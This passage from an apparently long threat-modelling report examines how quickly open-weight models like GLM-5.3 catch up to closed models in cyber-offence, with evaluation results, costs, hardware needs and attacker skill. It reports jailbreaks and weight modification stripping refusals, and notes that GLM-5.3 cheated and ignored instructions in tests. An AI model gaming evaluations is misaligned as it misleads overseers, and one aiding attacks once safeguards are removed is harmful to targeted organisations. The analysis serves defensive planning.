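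Two government bodies have since tested GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October, covered in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, which supports Z.ai's claim of a large gain.

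*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, also found that GLM-5.3 could build exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic says Mythos Preview was the first model with this ability. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close but not equal. If they were equal, the lag would be about four and a half months, from 7 April, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, to the end of August, when Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights.

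Anthropic and Z.ai both have reasons to overstate GLM-5.3's ability. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and evidence that a rival has released something similar to everyone supports Anthropic's warnings about the spread of such models. Z.ai advertises GLM-5.3 as good at security work. The results from CAISI, Japan's institute and Epoch are therefore more useful. They confirm that GLM-5.3 was a large step up for open models, though Epoch's index places it somewhat further from Mythos Preview than "nears" might suggest.

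Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model. On CyScenarioBench, an Irregular benchmark of similar attacks, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and its successor Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. The results are not directly comparable, because Irregular counted a scenario as completed by GLM-5.3 if any attempt succeeded. GLM-5.3's share of successful runs was at most 3 in 13, or 23%, and probably lower.

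Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes some of this behaviour as cheating. Taking forbidden shortcuts can inflate a model's score, though an attacker may not mind a model that breaks rules if it gets results. The violations occurred in separate evaluations from the multi-stage attacks, so they are no reason to discount the three successes.

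Epoch has also tried the model on real software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used it to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker who breaks into software through a new vulnerability must find the flaw and then build an exploit for it. A model may be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other, and Z.ai's own figures suggest this is true of GLM-5.3.

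GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). GLM-5.3 also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark, but SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that it did worse than Western models on other security tests. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, well below the 76.2 that the best closed models had averaged in July. Different testers produced these two scores, but the 22-point gap is much larger than the two or three points by which GLM-5.2's score varied between CAISI's reports.

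CyberGym gives the model a description of each vulnerability, and the model has to write code that makes the program crash. This is easier than finding vulnerabilities, which is what news reports say the benchmark tests. To prevent accidental successes, a crash counts only if the same code doesn't crash a repaired version of the program. Reproducing a crash corresponds to the lower part of the ExploitBench ladder. Closed models lead on the harder part, which is getting from a crash to full control of the program.

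The similar scores on CyberGym may also hide a difference in skill, because scores this close to the maximum don't separate models well. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so Epoch treats 95% as the maximum score, though it suspects the true maximum is lower.

When Epoch reviewed the evidence in June, there was no good public benchmark for finding unknown flaws. The evidence comes mostly from large searches of real software. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. These totals don't show which model is better, because they depend heavily on how much code people searched and how much money they spent.

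Spending also makes it hard to tell how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch points out that Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for the model, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms.

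Some evidence suggests that open models were already useful for this work. The security start-up AISLE says that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than searching a large program for it, so this doesn't prove that the small models would have found the flaws themselves. According to Epoch, Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This saves time for the people who check the results.

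An attacker with an open-weight model may therefore be closer to the frontier in finding flaws than in exploiting them. It is unclear how much closer, because the lags in months come mainly from tests of exploitation. This uncertainty is mostly a reason for defenders to be cautious, because a group with its own exploit writers gains a great deal from a model that can only find flaws, even if it would be of little use to a group without them.

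### Why the lags differ

The table shows the main results. AISI, Lyptus and Epoch gave their lags in months, and the other two follow from the models' dates.

| Evaluator | Date | Open model | Closest closed model | Lag | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | 70 narrow tasks |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | 70 narrow tasks |
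| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | cyber ranges |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | below Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months | cyber ranges |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | exploits and capture the flag |
| CAISI and AISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | none given | no estimate | exploits and a cyber range |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | GLM-5 | none given | 5.7 months | 291 tasks timed for humans |
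| Anthropic | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | near Mythos Preview | about 4.5 months if equal | building exploits |
| Barry (Epoch) | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months | index of many benchmarks |

Much of the disagreement between AISI and Epoch comes from measuring the gap to different dates. AISI measures from the closed model's release to the open model's release. Epoch measured to October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. When it was announced, GLM-5.3 was about four to five months behind the closed models ranked just above and below it in Epoch's index. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months therefore doesn't show that open models had slowed down since July.

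AISI found two different lags for GLM-5.2 because the lag depends on the type of task. The model had caught up with February's models on short tasks, but it could not keep going through a long attack as they could. An evaluator who tests mainly short tasks will report a shorter lag than one who tests whole attacks.

Evaluators also differ in how they match an open model to a closed one, and the method matters most when the best closed models have just improved sharply. The formula in the previous section uses the first closed model to score at least as high as the open one, while AISI and CAISI looked for one with similar results. If GLM-5.2 had scored slightly above Opus 4.6, the formula would have matched it to a closed model from March or April and given a lag of two or three months. The agencies would still have called it similar to Opus 4.6 and reported a lag of four months.

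A closed model's name can also be ambiguous. Testers used two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. An open model that matches only the early version is still behind the one that caused the alarm.

It isn't clear whether open models are further behind on cyber tasks than in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks and four months in general, but the general lag was six months under Epoch's stricter rule. CAISI found the opposite pattern for GLM-5.2. Its general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts it six months behind in general, compared with four months on cyber tasks.

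Developers can't use a general ranking to set the minimum cyber capability they assume attackers have. By Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release, yet it didn't complete a single exploit on ExploitBench. The general lead of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is likewise weak evidence that it is better than GLM-5.3 at hacking.

Closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke through AISI's hardest range, have also advanced the frontier since Epoch's October comparison. If GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model for cyber tasks on 5 December, the lag had grown to about eight months, counted from the release of Mythos Preview. If a newer open model had overtaken it, the lag was probably shorter and the minimum capability to assume attackers have was higher.

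## What keeps the lag short, and could it widen?

A planner who expects attackers to get today's frontier cyber ability within months assumes that the lag between closed and open-weight models will stay about the same. It will only if open-weight developers keep improving as fast as closed developers and keep publishing their weights.

### Following with a tenth of the computing power

Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies with far less computing power than their American competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. More computing power generally produces better models, so a gap that large ought to leave the Chinese companies far behind.

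Open-weight developers can compensate for having fewer resources by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, or training on the outputs of stronger models. Each of these shortens the lag only if it helps them more than it helps their better-resourced competitors, because a tenfold gap in resources is still tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies have an advantage in inventing new methods. Testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

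Copying a method is easier than inventing one, because methods spread through published papers, job changes and gossip. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced their own versions within months. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, from limited public information. Even a company that knows what to copy has to complete a training run, which may take three months. This helps explain why the lag is usually a matter of months. Closed developers can also copy open ones, by reading what they publish and hiring their staff.

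### How much does distillation contribute?

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it with a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It gave much larger numbers in September. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. It attributed 3.4 million to Z.ai over 17 days in June and July, shortly before the company announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI then also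 accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

Three US agencies, including the NSA, called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

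The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried, but not how much its models improved. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, tried to estimate the benefit in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February accusation. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, had 20 billion. Lambert accepted that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but did not think it was crucial.

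One of Lambert's reasons is that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, in ways that are hard to predict. Another is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A competitor's outputs can't replace the model's own attempts, and generating those attempts uses most of the computing power.

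Epoch AI attributes a larger effect to distillation. It guesses that a company can use distillation to reach similar broad ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller Qwen models reduced the computing power needed several-fold on a science benchmark and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark. Distillation therefore seems to save more computing power on narrow skills than on general ability. Hacking is a fairly narrow skill, but closed models' safeguards should make it harder to copy directly because they block many of the requests that would produce useful training data.

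Claims about particular models need some caution. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 came out at the end of May and GLM-5.2 in June, so Z.ai had a few weeks at most to collect outputs from Opus 4.8 and train on them.

Lambert's estimate is also out of date. In February, Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and Lambert reasonably called their effect negligible, but the July figure is 80 times as large. The point about reinforcement learning is still valid.

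Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, EconoTimes reports. If distillation is essential, open models trained after that should fall further behind, unless their developers turn to other closed models. If Lambert is right, the lag should hardly change. For now the evidence is mostly indirect. For example, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, forbade its researchers to distil competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

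### More training on the same base

A developer first trains a base model to predict large amounts of text, then turns it into an assistant or agent through further training, called post-training. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, came from post-training. The company announced the two models about two months apart.

GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 were largest in building exploits. Given six hours per task, GLM-5.2 succeeded on 39 of 869 ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.3 on 130. On CyberGym, where causing a crash is enough, the score rose only from 77.2% to 84.5%.

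*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) describes how Z.ai trained the model with reinforcement learning in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces than before. Z.ai's staff could not build enough of these, so AI agents built some. A separate AI grader scored the attempts, and Z.ai counted the scores only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them improved more than its ability to find them. Z.ai said that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

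A long lag is less likely on cyber tasks than in many other areas, because a developer can add a lot of hacking ability in a couple of months without training a new base model. It can also do so unintentionally, so its stated plans are a poor guide to how capable its next model will be. Reinforcement learning suits hacking because a computer can check whether an exploit succeeded. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, expects open models to stay close behind in coding for a similar reason. It is less clear how many times a developer can repeat such a gain on the same base model.

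### What could widen the lag

Limited access to computing power is the most obvious constraint on Chinese developers. US export controls restrict their supply of advanced chips, and China's own chip industry is behind, though Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services. American companies, meanwhile, are building data centres with millions of chips. In April, Epoch AI thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and saw reasons for it to grow. Epoch quotes Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, as saying that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening. But in June, according to Axios, Tang said that Z.ai would probably have an open rival to Claude Fable before the end of the year.

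Closed developers may also widen the lag by using their best models to speed up their own research, even if the difference in computing power stays the same. In April, Epoch described this effect as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

Withholding a model makes distillation harder, because competitors can't collect outputs from a model they can't use. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before selected outsiders did. Restrictions after release are less reliable. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. Competitors also learn from the announcement of a model alone that its abilities are within reach and worth pursuing.

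### Did open models repeat the April jump?

Past lags are least useful after a sudden jump at the frontier. Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend in cyber scores since early 2025 and found it seven months ahead, at a level the trend would not have reached until November 2026. Much of the improvement appeared on newer tests of building exploits and attacking networks. Some older benchmarks did not show it because the best models already scored close to the maximum.

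If open models follow the old trend six months behind and their developers can't repeat Mythos Preview's jump, an open model would reach Mythos Preview's level in about May 2027, 13 months after Mythos Preview. If the developers can copy whatever caused the jump, still with a six-month lag, an open model would get there in October 2026. AISI's July measurements could not show which would happen.

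Kimi K3, released that month, showed no sign of repeating the jump, since it completed no exploits on ExploitBench. The evidence from GLM-5.3 in August is mixed. Its ExploitBench score, by Z.ai's own measurement, is within three points of the score CAISI reported for Mythos Preview, so an open model came close to repeating the jump in building exploits in under five months.

Epoch's broader cyber index gives a less dramatic picture. Judging by how far GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were ahead of the trend, the three points between them represent about four months of progress, or 0.75 points a month. At that rate, the trend passed GLM-5.3's score of 160 in April. GLM-5.3's weights came out four to five months later, which is an ordinary lag behind the old trend. At the same rate, an open model would reach Mythos Preview's score of 165 in about March 2027, some 11 months after Mythos Preview. The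 calculation is rough because it combines scores from October with a trend from June.

scaling01 reached similar dates for general capability in July, by extending trends in Epoch's general index. Chinese models as a group would match Mythos Preview after 11 months. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave just under nine months, with a range for Z.ai of 6.6 to 12.5.

Cloutier and colleagues expect the lag to shorten. They argue that it follows a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and others work out how to copy it, with catching up taking half as long each time. By their count, open models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the present cycle. However, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to pass it. The catch-up time fell by less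 than a third if GPT-5.2 is used instead. The comparison also covers only three cycles, and it measures general ability rather than hacking.

### What could stop open releases?

Attackers benefit from an open developer's progress only if the developer publishes the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, during which it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require registration for their most capable hacking models and have no plan to end that requirement. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. The weights are now on the hosting site Hugging Face, whose page for the model lists 410,074 downloads in a month.

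The two-week delay adds little to a lag of several months, but it shows that a leading open developer is willing to hold back weights on security grounds. Each additional week of delay would add a week to the lag.

Business decisions could have a larger effect. Epoch AI describes how Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but the company then reportedly planned to keep its next one closed, and later said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Baidu moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success with R1. Such reversals make it hard to predict which companies will still be publishing their best models in a year.

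Governments could also intervene. In August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios. The administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models' cyber risks reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. American rules would have limited reach over Chinese companies, so a decision by the Chinese government could matter more. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, though they had announced no final policy.

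If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the lag would grow, but the floor would not drop, because attackers would keep the models they already have. The floor could rise somewhat, because people with enough computing power could train those models further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2's base model. A halt would help defenders by giving them time to fix the flaws that existing open models can find.

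### What range can a planner defend?

As of December 2026, a planner can reasonably expect an open-weight model to match a new closed model's cyber ability four to twelve months after the closed model's release. AISI and CAISI measured a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, and GLM-5.3 took only slightly longer to approach Mythos Preview in building exploits. The twelve-month figure allows for advances that open developers are slow to repeat. For broad cyber ability after ordinary progress at the frontier, the best guess is six to eight months. A developer setting deadlines for its defences should assume four months, because being late does more harm than being early.

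Mythos Preview, which will be eight months old on 7 December, will soon test the twelve-month upper end of the lag estimate. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index by the end of the year, the upper end should come down to about nine months. If none has done so by April 2027, twelve months is too short.

The lower end should fall to two or three months if independent testers find that an open model has matched a closed one that quickly, especially on attacks across a whole network, where open models have been furthest behind. It should rise if open models trained since Anthropic's October safeguards repeatedly take longer than six months to catch up, or if Z.ai or Moonshot starts holding back weights for months.

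## What limits an attacker who has downloaded the weights?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model still has to get past its safeguards, pay to run it, find machines with enough memory to hold it and know how to use it in an attack. The safeguards are the weakest of these limits, because the attacker can alter or remove all of them. A lack of money or hardware stops some individuals but few organised groups. Skill is the most serious limit, though attackers can buy some of it.

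### Which safeguards come with the download?

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans all depend on the developer's servers, so they don't restrict a person who copies only the weights. Developers can publish classifiers too, as the French company Mistral did with Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web. Such tools help honest companies that host open models for others, but an attacker has no reason to install one.

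Refusal training comes with the download because it adjusts some of the same weights that store the model's other abilities. It teaches the model to decline a task but doesn't remove the ability to do it. Anyone who has the weights can adjust them again, and the developer can't prevent this. AISI says that refusal training is often easy to reverse for people with this access.

Z.ai used both sorts of protection for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights, so any screening and monitoring work Z.ai did during its two-week delay protects only the service it hosts.

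### How often do open models refuse?

An attacker may not need to remove the refusals. In July, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or getting past security software. The model refused most of them. CAISI also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model it tested. With the jailbreak, GLM-5.2 still refused most requests and tended to give less detailed answers.

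CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and a security researcher testing a fix may need the same exploit as an intruder. The technical task alone gives a model little basis for telling them apart. The exploit is also more useful to an attacker than an answer to an openly criminal question.

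The safety non-profit SaferAI found even fewer refusals. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

On paper, GLM-5.3 has stronger safeguards than GLM-5.2, but in Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic benefits from this comparison, but CAISI and SaferAI, which have no product to sell, found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. A security consultant told Axios that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak for hacking.

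All these tests measured what people could get from a model by asking. CAISI left the refusal training in place and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

### Can a safeguard survive modification?

Researchers have tried to make models' refusals survive changes to the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive in 21 open-weight models, using nine ways of modifying them. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against such changes.

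For each model and method, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations. They looked for the one that weakened the safeguards most while lowering the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They graded the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the answers complied. Every model, including the five hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under at least one method.

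This result is stronger because the search limited how much ability the model could lose. Without that limit, the search sometimes produced a model that complied readily but was too damaged to be much use.

Developers of hardened models have often reported much better results than independent testers have. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers on hardening often report defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. The best defences held for only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

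The 21 models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the larger models in a follow-up test had at most 70 billion. GLM-5, the first model in the series that includes GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, has 744 billion, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Modifying a model of that size takes more hardware and care, but only one person has to do it, because anyone can copy the resulting file. In September the blogger jyn reported that an altered version of GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller release, was available about a week after the original. The altered version's makers said that it refused none of the 320 harmful requests in a test.

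Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes its refusals still can't get that knowledge from it. This is harder for hacking than for a subject such as dangerous pathogens, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as repairing one, and developers want their models to be good at repairs.

The second premise of the floor assumption, that nobody can enforce a model's safeguards after release, is therefore well supported. Altering the weights may make the model a little less capable, and jyn expects altered copies to score slightly lower on hacking tests. But CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber ability with its refusal training intact, so an attacker who uses the original model for the same kind of work gets the full ability that CAISI measured.

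### What does a run cost?

AISI compared prices for pairs of models with similar scores on its narrow tasks. The table gives the price of one 100-million-token run on a cyber range, and the average price per narrow task, counting only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Closed model | Open model | Range run, closed | Range run, open | Narrow task, closed | Narrow task, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
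| Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 | $1.19 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

At these prices, the hypothetical criminal group with $50,000 for computing could pay for more than 1,000 range runs with GLM-5.2, or about 42,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro gets less far in each run, but an attacker could repeat a failed attempt dozens of times for the price of one run with GLM-5.2.

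A range run with GLM-5.2 costs 46 cents per million tokens. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists higher prices from Z.ai for the newer model, at $1.40 per million tokens of new input and $4.40 per million of output. The run's average is probably lower because most of the tokens come from the agent rereading its own earlier work, and Z.ai charges only 26 cents per million tokens for text that its servers have recently processed.

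AISI based its cost figures on the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open models through other hosts and warns that real costs may vary. An attacker who wants secrecy will also avoid Z.ai's own service, and the cost of running a private copy depends on the machines it needs.

### Machines for 744 billion parameters

At 8-bit precision, each parameter takes up one byte, so 744 billion parameters take up 744 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, has 141 gigabytes. Six H200s could barely hold the weights, but running the model also takes memory for the text that each agent has read so far. A standard server has eight H200s with a total of 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 384 gigabytes for that text once the weights are loaded. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* also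 puts the requirement at eight H200s.

The hardware an attacker needs depends heavily on the precision of the weights. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1,488 gigabytes and no longer fit on one such server. At 4 bits, they take up 372 gigabytes and fit on three H200s, but the model usually loses some ability. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits because Z.ai seems to serve customers at that precision. An attacker with one server can therefore run roughly the model that CAISI tested.

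Smaller models run on much cheaper hardware. jyn estimates that hardware for GLM-5.3-flash costs between $5,000 and $15,000, and one user got about 20 tokens a second from a GPU that cost around $6,000. That is about 1.7 million tokens a day, enough for one agent but not a large team of them. jyn expected the model to be about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 or a little worse, but had no test scores for it.

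An attacker who wants to run the full-sized model can buy a server, rent one or pay a company that already hosts the model. Buying costs several hundred thousand dollars and involves the fewest outsiders. Renting is much cheaper for a short campaign. The rental company has the customer's payment details, which may be stolen, but it doesn't normally see what the customer asks the model. A commercial host is the cheapest and easiest option, but it can keep logs and ban customers, as the developer of a closed model can. An attacker who uses one therefore gives up much of the privacy that makes open weights attractive.

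### Why private hosting costs more or less than the list price

A company that sells access to a model serves many customers on the same machines at once, so they share the cost of each GPU. The company may add a profit margin, or sell below cost to win customers. Someone who rents a private server pays for every hour, however little of its capacity they use.

Suppose a GPU rents for $3 an hour, an eight-GPU server therefore costs $24 an hour, and one agent takes 20 hours to finish a range run. The run then costs $480, about ten times AISI's figure for GLM-5.2. If the server can handle ten agents in the same 20 hours, each run costs $48, which is close to the list price. With 20 agents, each run costs $24. Private hosting is therefore much cheaper per run for an attacker who uses many agents at once, whether the attacker targets many companies or searches one company's software for flaws.

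At the assumed rent, the server costs about $17,500 a month, so the group with $50,000 could run it continuously for almost three months. Many individuals could not afford that, but many companies spend more on a single security engineer over the same period, including taxes and benefits.

### Does skill still hold attackers back?

In an article written shortly after GLM-5.2 came out in June, Saxe argued that the model removed the main obstacle for attackers who wanted AI help, which was having to rely on closed models for long tasks. Attackers had to keep replacing banned accounts and coax the model into helping, and even then the provider's logs could later expose their targets and techniques. Saxe thought this risk had held many of them back. According to Saxe, GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model that people widely accepted as able to work through long tasks as an agent, and running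 a private copy leaves no logs with anyone else.

Saxe also predicted an illicit market in hosted models. Criminals already sell each other malware, stolen passwords and access to companies' networks, so they could also sell access to an open-weight model. Customers would not need a server or anyone who knew how to run one. Underground marketplaces already sell jailbroken models, so they would only have to add a better one.

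However, monitoring by closed providers didn't deter the hacker in Uren's case, who used closed models despite the logs. Avoiding that monitoring matters more to attackers who depend on secrecy, such as intelligence services, which are among the attackers a frontier developer has most reason to fear.

A reader who replied to Saxe objected that large models are still difficult to deploy, and that commercial hosts are risky for criminals because they monitor their customers. The reader suggested these as reasons why DeepSeek's V4 models, which had seemed very capable, had not become popular with malicious users.

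Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, was also less alarmed than Saxe. He told Axios in June that many of the AI-written exploits and pieces of malware that researchers had found in use weren't very good. Across the criminal world, the skill needed to expand attacks greatly with AI "has not caught up with the desire to do so". In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Nathan Lambert still saw no serious attack publicly attributed to the model, according to the Donweb blog's *GLM-5.3*. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence about attackers' skill, because victims can rarely tell which model an intruder used.

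Saxe mostly describes what a determined attacker can now obtain, while Baker mostly describes what attackers in general have managed to do with it. Baker's remark could be accurate even if a few dozen skilled groups use the models well. It also predates GLM-5.3, which needs less help from its user to build an exploit.

How much an attacker's lack of skill protects a developer depends on which skill is missing. Running a large model on a rented server is ordinary engineering that many companies do. Free software handles much of the work, and a criminal group can hire someone who has done it before. Building a good harness is harder, but the group can copy a published one.

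Attackers also need good judgement, which is harder to buy. They have to choose a way into the target, notice when the model has gone wrong and avoid setting off alarms. Even jyn, who considers cheap hacking models an imminent threat, concedes that getting from a vague instruction to a working exploit may still take extensive human involvement. Mistakes are more likely to get an attacker caught if the target has good monitoring, so poor judgement limits attacks on a frontier developer more than attacks on a small company that doesn't monitor its network.

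### Who counts as a capable attacker?

For the floor assumption, a capable attacker is a person or group that can do three things:

- spend roughly $20,000 a month on computing, or get the same computing power by theft
- set up a large open-weight model in a good harness, or hire someone who can
- carry out an intrusion with what the model finds, including the parts that the model does badly.

Without the last condition, the definition would cover anyone who can afford to rent the server. A beginner with enough money can still fail inside a well-defended network, because the best open-weight models do not yet make up for a complete lack of experience with such networks. The definition does not require the ability to find new vulnerabilities or write exploits, because the model helps with those tasks.

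Intelligence services and established ransomware groups qualify easily. The hypothetical group of fifteen also qualifies, because it has two competent intruders and can pay for the server and an engineer to run the model. A teenager with a gaming computer and no experience breaking into computer systems does not qualify, even with a copy of the weights.

Many cases are less clear. A skilled intruder who works alone may be able to afford a machine that runs GLM-5.3-flash but not one that runs the full-sized GLM-5.3. The developer should count that person as capable and assume they have help from at least the smaller model. If independent tests show that the smaller model is nearly as good as GLM-5.3, the $20,000 threshold no longer serves a purpose. Illicit hosting would have a similar effect, because a subscription would replace both the server and the engineer, leaving experience of breaking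 into networks as the only condition.

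## Have open-weight models produced working attacks?

Open-weight models have built working exploits for up-to-date software, and in August 2026 an attacker used an open-weight model to break into hundreds of organisations. This supports the fourth premise of the floor assumption, that the models' cyber capability matters in real attacks as well as in tests. The support is weaker for well-defended targets, because nearly half of the attacker's known victims were in education and the attacker got in through flaws that were already public.

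### Turning Firefox fixes into attacks

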